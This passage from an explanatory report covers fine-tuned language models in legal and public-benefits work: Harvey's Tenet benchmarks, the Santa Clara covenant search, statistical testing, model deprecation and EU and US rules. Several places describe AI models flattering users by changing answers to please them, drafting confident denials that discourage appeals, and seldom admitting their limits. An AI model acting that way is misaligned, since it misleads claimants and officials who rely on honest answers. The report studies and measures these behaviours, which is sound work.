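Harvey also used the benchmark to find models that change their answers to please the user. Harvey asked the same question about a clause in an investment agreement neutrally, then as a fund manager looking for a loophole, then as an investor hoping to gain from the clause. A reliable model should predict the same outcome each time. A benefits office could copy this test by asking whether a claimant qualifies, first neutrally, then as her adviser, then as a manager who wants to save money.

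### Tenet

Harvey returned to training with Tenet, which it introduced on August 20, 2026 as a research preview. Harvey made it from Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, using reinforcement learning on about 1,750 simulated legal assignments. Each assignment has a short request from a partner, a set of client documents, and a rubric of pass-or-fail criteria, 50 on average. Training works as follows:

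1. The model attempts an assignment eight times, searching the documents and writing the finished work.
2. Another model grades each attempt. The reward depends on the share of criteria met and the number of legal issues solved, with a bonus for meeting every criterion.
3. Training compares each reward R with the average for the eight attempts, R̄, and divides the difference by a measure of their spread, s:

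advantage = (R − R̄) / s

Harvey trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter across the whole network, using about 150 processors for two months. The training makes attempts that score above a baseline more likely and the others less likely. Harvey used no customer data. According to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*, lawyers invented mock disputes and case files for the training. This keeps the model from copying mistakes in old client files, but it also gives the model no practice on real files.

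Fireworks AI, whose platform Harvey used for the training, gives these scores:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Tenet |
|---|---|---|
| Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) | 10.8% | 19.7% |
| LAB Contracts | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| APEX Agents, corporate law | 58.8% | 74.0% |
| Redline Bench | 49.3% | 55.5% |

Harvey created LAB and LAB Contracts, where a task counts as completed only if the work meets every criterion. The LAB Contracts score comes from 50 tasks, so a 2-point gain is one more completed task. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, an outside leaderboard, lists 120 tasks in the private LAB set, so Tenet's gain there is about 11 tasks. Treating the two runs as separate samples gives a rough 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 18 points for that gain. Because both models faced the same tasks, a task-by-task comparison might narrow the interval.

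Some of the gains also come from the software around the model. On APEX Agents, Kimi K3's score of 58.8% comes from Mercor, which owns the test, while Harvey ran Tenet in its own software. The untuned Kimi K3 scored 67.5% when Harvey ran it in that software, so training accounts for about 6.5 of Tenet's 15.2-point lead over Mercor's score for Kimi K3.

The same problem affects LAB, because Harvey ran Tenet itself but took Kimi K3's score from Vals AI. Moonshot AI cites a score of 26.7% for the untuned Kimi K3 from another testing company, Artificial Analysis, which used different software and a different grader. The two scores for the same model differ by about 16 points, nearly twice the gain that Harvey reports for Tenet.

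A vendor's own benchmark can show that training improved the skills the vendor chose to measure. Harvey kept the test tasks out of the training data, so Tenet could not have memorized their answers. But the training assignments have the same structure as the test, and practice with that structure probably helps, just as practice with the answer format did on the Bangladeshi bar examination. Redline Bench is better evidence of a wider benefit because another company, Crosby, created it and Harvey used Crosby's standard setup. APEX Agents is less independent because its creator, Mercor, also helped Harvey build its training data.

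Harvey reports that Tenet kept its parent model's performance on tests of legal knowledge. The announcement has no results for calibration or for refusing harmful requests.

### What the scores leave out

A model can score well on a rubric and still invent facts. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, which the company developed with Harvey, gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria but averaged 1.68 such hallucinations per task, and its final score was 8.9%. GPT-6.2 Astra met 93.8% of the criteria but averaged only 0.06 hallucinations per task and scored 15.0%. The LAB scoring used for Tenet's August results had no separate hallucination check.

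Astra for Law, which has a built-in legal search index, had the highest score in this test, 20.8%. *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research* (Riley, 2026) reported its launch in September. Astra for Law scored about 6 points higher than the plain GPT-6.2 Astra, and the difference may come from the search index, other changes, or both.

General models have also improved since Tenet appeared. On Vals AI's revised version of LAB, dated November 19, 2026, Gemini 4 Argon scored 27.1% and the untuned Kimi K3 scored 12.9%. Tenet is not listed. If it kept its August lead of 9 points over Kimi K3, it would score about 22%, behind five other models.

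Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria but completed only 27.1% of the tasks. Small failure rates add up across criteria, as they do across the steps of a retrieval system. If each detail in a benefits letter had a 96.3% chance of being correct, a letter with ten independent details would be entirely correct only 69% of the time (0.963¹⁰).

Harvey trained its own model, Tenet, for reasons beyond accuracy. The Next Web points out that Harvey pays a rival whenever it sends customers' work to that rival's model. The decision to train Tenet therefore doesn't prove that general models were failing at legal work.

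Harvey reports a clearer saving on Review Table, a product that extracts information from up to 10,000 documents at a time. It trained GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, for the task. The trained model scored 12.1 points higher on citation quality than the best alternatives, at about a tenth of the cost per table cell. It also learned to abstain when a question did not apply to a document. These are again the company's own figures, but the task is much narrower than legal work in general.

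### Racial covenants in Santa Clara County

Santa Clara County, California, used a fine-tuned model for the similarly narrow job of finding racial covenants, which are clauses in property deeds that bar people of certain races from buying or living in a home. The US Supreme Court held them unenforceable in 1948, but the text remains in old records. California ordered every county in 2021 to find and strike these clauses, according to *AI for Scaling Legal Reform* (2025). Santa Clara County had more than 24 million deed documents, far too many for staff to read.

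Stanford's RegLab, a research group that works with government agencies, first tried simpler methods. StateScoop reports that a keyword search that allowed for variations in wording had a false-positive rate of 2.2%. If that rate held for all 5.2 million records in the project, the search would wrongly flag about 114,000. The team also tried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, but the results were disappointing, possibly because their training data contained few deeds.

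According to Stanford RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the researchers then collected examples from eight US counties and fine-tuned an open model from the French company Mistral. In a summary of the project, the University of Graz describes the model's precision and recall on deed pages as near perfect. Precision is the share of flagged pages that contain a covenant, and recall is the share of covenants that the model finds. The model found about 7,500 covenants at a small fraction of the cost of proprietary systems.

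The team estimates that the model saved 86,500 hours of work. That is almost exactly one minute for each of the 5.2 million deeds that Stanford Law School counts, so the figure probably represents the time staff would have needed to read them all. The county could never have spared that time, so the model's practical benefit was to make the search possible.

People still make the final decisions. A county official told KEYT that staff check what the model finds and then send it to the county's lawyers. Even at ten minutes each, checking 7,500 covenants would take only 1,250 hours.

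These checks catch false alarms but not covenants that the model missed. If it missed one covenant in ten, about 830 would remain, or one in every 6,200 unflagged records, so staff could read thousands of those records at random without finding any. Evidence that the model misses few covenants therefore has to come from test pages that people have already labeled.

The task suited fine-tuning unusually well. The answer is on the page, so the model does not need to remember a rule or notice that a document is missing. The wording is old and will not change. A person can quickly confirm each result by reading one clause. If the model misses a covenant, the clause that remains is already void, whereas a wrong benefits letter can leave a household without money for heating.

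The project's comparison with general models is also dated. A general model from late 2026 might find covenants as reliably as the tuned one, though running a large model over millions of pages would probably still cost more.

The benefits office may best apply this example by cleaning its own archive. A small fine-tuned model could search old files for appeals that nobody answered or letters that cite a repealed regulation. Staff would check every result, and the model would not write to claimants.

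### Errors that never enter the record

Reports of success usually come from organizations that benefit from publishing them. OpenAI described a model it had built for a customer, and Fireworks AI sells the service that Harvey used to train Tenet. An agency that abandons a pilot has little reason to report it, so the published cases are probably more favorable than the typical one.

Even an honest internal record can miss most errors. Suppose the benefits office sends 50,000 letters a year, of which 1,000 are wrong. Half of these errors hurt the claimant, and a tenth of those claimants appeal. Claimants who were overpaid are unlikely to report it. The office learns of 50 errors from the appeals, so its error rate looks like 0.1% when it is really 2%.

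The number of appeals can also fall even if the office's decisions have not improved. A model fine-tuned on officers' letters may learn to write confident, official-sounding denials, which claimants may be less likely to challenge.

Records of use also usually cannot show what fine-tuning contributed. An office may introduce a tuned model, a better search system and a new checklist in the same month. If errors then fall, any of the three could be the cause. Even Colorado's randomized trial could not separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of the whole tool.

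Case records can provide strong evidence that a particular failure is possible. The record of Michigan's fraud-detection system showed that an automated system could falsely accuse thousands of people, although that system was not a fine-tuned language model. A test on a few hundred sample claims could not have demonstrated harm on that scale.

### When the supplier retires the parent model

A fine-tuned model can become unavailable even if it works well. OpenAI launched fine-tuning for GPT-4o in August 2024, promising better performance and accuracy (*Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o*, 2024), and began closing the service less than two years later. The dates below come from OpenAI's current schedule and an earlier version, OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

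| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organizations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| July 2, 2026 | Organizations that have not used a tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer train one |
| October 23, 2026 | Planned shutdown of tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano |
| January 6, 2027 | Remaining customers can no longer start training jobs |
| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, along with their tuned versions |

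The last two dates are eight days apart, so an office that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on January 6 would have about a week to use the tuned model. One customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* asked whether the money spent on a tuned GPT-4.1 mini had been wasted.

OpenAI announced the January 14 shutdown on October 14, 2026, giving customers three months' notice. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three for specialized variants, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster timeline. The schedule includes no reason for giving these models three months. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep using a retired model.

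Suppose the benefits office spent two months preparing letters, one month training GPT-4.1 mini and four months testing it. The office could not repeat those seven months of work in the three months after the October notice. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, but that model has different weights and its errors may affect different households, so the old test results would not show whether it is safe to use.

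The office can keep its training examples, test files and officers' corrections if it stored them itself. OpenAI is also closing its Evals platform, where customers could build and run tests of their models, and had scheduled the shutdown for November 30, 2026. An office that kept its tests only there would have to move them before it could check a replacement model.

If the office used an untuned model from the same supplier, it would still have to replace the model when the supplier shut it down. OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, about 16 months after its release. The office would have to test the replacement but would not have to train it first. If the regulations and case file are already in the input, moving to another model mostly means adjusting the instructions and rerunning the tests.

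Another supplier may offer fine-tuning for longer. In May 2026, Microsoft still listed GPT-4o mini among the models its customers could fine-tune. Before paying for a training job, the office should ask how long the supplier will run the tuned model, since that may matter much more than when the supplier stops offering fine-tuning.

An office has more control over an open-weight model because it can keep the files and run the model on its own computers. Colorado chose such a model for privacy, and the choice also protects it from a supplier's shutdown dates. The office is then responsible for hardware and security, and it must store the parent model along with the LoRA adapter.

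According to The Next Web, Kimi K3's license lets others build on the model, but companies that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million in any 12 months need a separate agreement with Moonshot AI. A benefits office is unlikely to reach that limit, but if it buys a product built on Kimi K3, it may depend on its supplier's agreement with Moonshot AI.

Retiring a model can also make an old decision harder to examine. If a tuned GPT-4.1 mini drafts a denial in December and is retired before the claimant appeals in February, the office cannot rerun the claim with a corrected pay slip to see whether the draft would have changed. Its only evidence of the model's part in the decision would be the stored case file, the draft and the officer's edits.

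## How much testing a claim of fitness needs

Appeals reveal only a small share of wrong letters, so the benefits office has to look for errors itself before a tuned model drafts letters to real claimants. It should first set the highest rate of wrong letters it would accept and decide which mistakes count, including a wrong decision or a missing notice of the right to appeal but not a misplaced comma. The test files should resemble the claims the office expects, and none should have appeared in the training data.

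### The rule of three

Suppose each letter has the same probability p of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that n letters contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The office wants the error rate at which a faultless test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if a test of n independent cases finds no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A system that makes no errors in a test of 100 letters could therefore still have an error rate of about 3%, or 1,500 wrong letters a year in an office that sends 50,000. Showing that the rate is below 0.1%, or 50 wrong letters a year, takes about 3,000 cases with no errors.

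The confidence level means that a model with an error rate of 0.1% or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time. A model with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would usually fail too, because it would get through 3,000 letters without an error only 22% of the time.

If the test finds errors, the office needs a slightly longer calculation. Suppose it finds two in 3,000 letters, an observed rate of 0.07%. Let m = np be the number of errors to expect at error rate p. The chance of finding two or fewer is approximately

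e⁻ᵐ (1 + m + m²/2),

which equals 5% when m is 6.3. The upper limit is therefore 6.3/3,000 = 0.21%, or 105 wrong letters a year. Although the observed rate is below 0.1%, the test has not shown that the true rate is.

| Errors found | Upper limit after 3,000 cases | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 4,750 |
| 2 | 0.21% | 6,300 |
| 5 | 0.35% | 10,500 |
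| 10 | 0.57% | 17,000 |

The office should choose the number of test cases before it starts testing. If it keeps adding cases until the result looks good enough, a bad model has many chances to pass.

The cases also have to be independent. If the 3,000 letters are ten near-identical monthly letters to each of 300 households, the model will tend to get all ten right or all ten wrong. The test then contains little more information than 300 cases would, and the upper limit is closer to 1%.

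### Rare kinds of claim

A random sample contains few rare cases. If 1% of claims involve child support, a sample of 3,000 will include about 30. Even if the model handles all 30 correctly, its error rate on such claims could still be nearly 10%. To show an error rate below 1%, the office needs a separate sample of about 300 child support claims. Incomplete files also need their own sample, because the earlier calculation for 50,000 letters showed that testing only complete files could favor the worse model.

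Testing many kinds of claim separately makes it more likely that at least one passes wrongly. If the model's error rate is exactly at the limit for ten kinds, the chance that at least one passes is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). To keep that chance below 5%, the office can allow each kind only a 0.5% chance of passing wrongly, which changes the rule from 3/n to 5.3/n and raises the sample for each kind from 300 to 530. The office receives fewer child support claims than that in a year, so it could use older files with the rules of their time, or have officers write realistic new ones. Copies of one file with the amounts changed would help find faults, but they would not count as independent cases.

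### Several training runs

A test of one tuned model applies only to that set of weights, and the refusal tests showed that results can vary widely between training runs that differ only in their random seeds. To claim that its training method is reliable, the office has to train and test several adapters. Three good runs would be some evidence, but even if 63% of all runs were bad, three runs would all be good about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

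The office may reasonably train several adapters and keep the best one. It should choose the adapter using one set of files and run the final test on another, because the best score in the first comparison is probably partly due to luck.

### Checking the scoring

Faulty scoring can make an effect look large when it is small or absent, as happened with the apostrophe error in the refusal tests and the required answer line in the Bangladeshi law examination. Experts in benefits law should therefore read a random sample of the letters that the scoring software passed, as well as those it failed.

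They should also measure how many errors the software misses. An officer can plant known errors in correct letters and count how many the software flags. If it catches a share s of them and flags nothing in the real test, the upper limit becomes

p ≈ 3/(n · s).

With software that catches half of all errors, 3,000 letters without a flag show only that the error rate is below 0.2%.

Planted errors can also test the officers who sign the letters. If a model gets 2% of letters wrong and officers catch 80% of the mistakes, 0.4% of letters still go out wrong. Officers may catch fewer once they have seen hundreds of good drafts in a row, so the planted errors should be rare and unannounced.

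### Testing again after a change

Every retraining produces new weights, and a new parent model changes nearly everything, so the old test result no longer applies. A change to another part of the system can matter just as much. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital where one system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds. An update makes the risk estimate more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm may then perform worse, even though it hasn't changed, because its makers tested it with the old estimates. In the benefits office, a new search component could likewise make the model that writes the letters perform worse.

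Retesting takes a lot of staff time. If an officer needs ten minutes to check a letter, checking 3,000 letters takes 500 hours. The average saving in Colorado's trial was four seconds a draft, though that figure is statistically uncertain. At that rate, a tuned model used for 50,000 drafts a year would save about 56 hours a year, so one full test would take as much time as the model saves in about nine years.

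The office can reduce the work by keeping the old test files and their verified decisions. Software can compare the new model's decisions with the verified ones, and officers can concentrate on the letters where the two differ. They should still read some of the others, since a letter can state the right decision but give an invented reason for it. Each round also needs new files, because if staff repeatedly adjust the model to fix errors on the same 3,000 files, it will eventually do better on those files than on new claims.

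### A four-arm comparison

A test of the finished system shows whether it is good enough, but not whether fine-tuning helped. To find that out, the office can compare four versions, or arms, built from one parent model:

- Plain: the parent model with the case file.
- Tuned: the fine-tuned model with the case file.
- Retrieval: the parent model with the case file and retrieved regulations.
- Both: the fine-tuned model with the case file and the same retrieved regulations.

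The training examples and the search should draw on the same collection of documents, so that neither method has better information. Half of the training examples could include the regulations and half could leave them out, to prepare the tuned model for both of its arms. All four arms should get the same instructions and a sample letter, so that the parent model does not lose points just for using the wrong format. The office would train at least three adapters, and the graders would not know which arm produced each letter.

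Each arm then faces four tests: complete files for accuracy, files with a document removed for abstention, stated confidence against actual results for calibration, and improper requests based on the office's own work for refusals. These invented results show how to read the outcome:

| Arm | Correct letters | Asks for missing document | Calibration error (ECE) | Refuses improper requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
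| Plain | 60% | 70% | 0.12 | 95% |
| Tuned | 80% | 50% | 0.06 | 88% |
| Retrieval | 93% | 72% | 0.10 | 93% |
| Both | 94% | 55% | 0.05 | 86% |

An office that will supply the regulations anyway should compare the last two rows, where fine-tuning adds 1 point of accuracy, rather than the first two, where it adds 20. In the last two rows, fine-tuning also improves calibration, but it lowers abstention by 17 points and refusals by 7. With 45,000 complete files and 5,000 incomplete ones, that means 450 more correct letters and 850 more letters written without a necessary document.

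Detecting a small difference takes a large sample. If fine-tuning corrects 2% of the letters and spoils another 1%, a test of 3,000 letters would show 60 corrected and 30 spoiled, a split that chance alone would very rarely produce. A test of 500 letters would show 10 corrected and 5 spoiled, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time.

### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

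The European Union's AI Act puts special duties on "high-risk" systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes several in public administration and the courts:

- evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, and granting or denying them
- helping to examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits
- evaluating the reliability of evidence in law enforcement
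- assisting judicial authorities, or serving a similar role in alternative dispute resolution.

A law firm's tool for advising its own clients does not seem to fall under the last of these.

The benefits office's model would stay on the list of high-risk systems even if an officer signed off on its decisions. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on a system's intended purpose, which human involvement cannot change. A provider can claim an exemption for a system that does a narrow procedural task, prepares for a human assessment or improves work a person has already completed, as long as it does not profile people. Software that corrects the grammar of a finished letter might qualify, but a model that reads pay slips and works out whether a claimant is entitled to benefits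 probably would not, because the exemption does not cover functions whose output materially influences an individual case.

Most of the duties fall on the "provider", normally the company that develops the system. Under Article 25 of the Act, somebody else takes them on in three situations, which the European Commission summarizes:

1. They put their own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market or in use.
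2. They substantially modify such a system, and it remains high-risk.
3. They change the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

An office that fine-tunes a general assistant to decide benefits claims would be in the third situation. Using the assistant without fine-tuning would not change that. In one of Schnurr's examples, a company builds a recruiting tool by sending CVs and a prepared prompt to an unmodified general system, and becomes a provider because it has given the system a new purpose. The position is less clear when staff have a general assistant for everyday work and some of them use it to summarize applicants' CVs. Similar uncertainty would apply if a benefits officer asked such an assistant to summarize a lease.

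Suppose the office instead buys a benefits system that its maker has already assessed as high-risk, and retrains it every year on new letters. Whether the retraining is a substantial modification depends largely on whether the original assessment anticipated it. Replacing the underlying general model raises the same question. Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broadly to define that first assessment, which affects who pays for later ones. In May 2026 the Commission was still preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

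The Act also places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, but ordinary fine-tuning is very unlikely to trigger them. The Commission generally presumes a significant change when a modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). For a model with as much pretraining as Olmo 3, a third would be roughly 2 trillion tokens. The benefits office's ten-year archive has about 200 million, so ten passes through it would be only 0.1% of the threshold. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a company that does only modest fine-tuning remains the provider of an AI system but does not become the provider of a general-purpose model.

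The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2, 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus moved the date to December 2, 2027. The amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new date for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, is August 2, 2028. Older systems intended for public authorities have until August 2, 2030, although a significant change to their design can make the duties apply sooner.

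### US federal requirements

The main rules for US federal agencies' use of AI come from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a 2025 memo by Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget. Under the memo, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must presume that AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for deciding claims for critical benefits, checking continued eligibility or detecting fraud. An official who concludes otherwise has to explain why in writing. The memo does not cover the courts or state agencies such as Colorado's labor department.

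Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world results. An agency without access to the model can send it queries and examine the answers. The agency must also write an impact assessment, have it reviewed by someone who was not involved in the development, and get a signature from the official who accepts the risk. Its later duties include monitoring the system, training staff and letting affected people appeal. The agency must explain how it will reassess the system after significant modifications, meaning changes that make earlier evaluations misleading. Retraining the benefits model or replacing its parent model could easily count as such a change.

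Agencies complied unevenly with the April 3, 2026 deadline for applying these practices. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Veterans Affairs reported on all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, after withdrawing or retiring four others. NASA had not completed the independent review of its only high-impact use. The Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified some uses as "not high-impact", which exempted them.

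That exemption could widen under a later interpretation by the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring. In August 2026, OPM advised agencies on AI that evaluates job applicants. It argued that the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting it, because the review supplies its own justification. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026) that a tool can strongly influence an outcome and still be exempt from the required safeguards.

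OPM's advice concerns hiring, but a federal benefits agency could apply the same reasoning to letters that an officer checks and signs. The argument depends on how well the officer catches mistakes, which the planted errors would measure. The European draft guidelines take nearly the opposite approach, since they treat human oversight as a duty for high-risk systems and not as a reason to classify a system as lower risk.

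### What the rules leave to the office

Article 15 of the AI Act requires a benefits model to have an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions for use. Vought requires testing and evidence of the expected benefit compared with existing processes. Neither set of rules includes a maximum error rate, a minimum number of test cases or a required number of training runs. An agency could test 100 letters, find no errors and report the result truthfully, even if its model got 3% of letters wrong.

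European technical standards may eventually fill some of these gaps, but they are late. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, gives that delay as one reason for the changes to the Act.

The City of Amsterdam has tried to work out for itself what a public body should test. In *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) began with an advisory board of nine city experts, including policymakers, project managers and a diversity officer. Seven of them rated ten possible values and ranked inclusion and factuality highest. The board members said they could accept a model failing to answer if it was honest about its limits, so the team added honesty as a separate measure. It also interviewed 18 staff members and surveyed 429 users of the city's internal chatbot, who cared most about quality and factuality.

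The resulting benchmark compares more than 30 models in Dutch on factuality, honesty, social bias, energy use, cost and openness about training data. It also tests how well they summarize text and simplify official language. The honesty test has 530 prompts that a model should not simply answer, for instance because they contain a false premise or leave out necessary information. Three language models judge the replies, and the team checked their judgments against human ones.

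GPT-5 had the highest factuality score, 0.76, but the lowest honesty score, acknowledging its limits on only 14% of the prompts. The older GPT-4o did so on 43%. The team had turned the models' reasoning off or down as far as possible, so GPT-5 might do better in normal use. Two models made specifically for Dutch were in the lowest of five categories for factuality, but one of them, GEITje, was the only model to reach the top category for simplifying text. A specialist model could therefore be a good choice for rewording letters but a poor one for deciding what they should say.

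Samson and colleagues deliberately kept most tests to between 100 and 1,000 items, partly to save energy, and argue that a difference of one percentage point rarely matters when a government chooses a model. That is sensible for a first selection, but in the benefits office one point is 500 letters a year. They recommend using the benchmark to make a shortlist, then relying on tests of the actual task and expert judgment. The benchmark's factuality questions come from translated general tests. Board members also wanted tests of retrieval with the city's own documents, but the benchmark does not currently include them. A benefits office could use the results to choose two or three parent models and then run the four-arm comparison on its own files.
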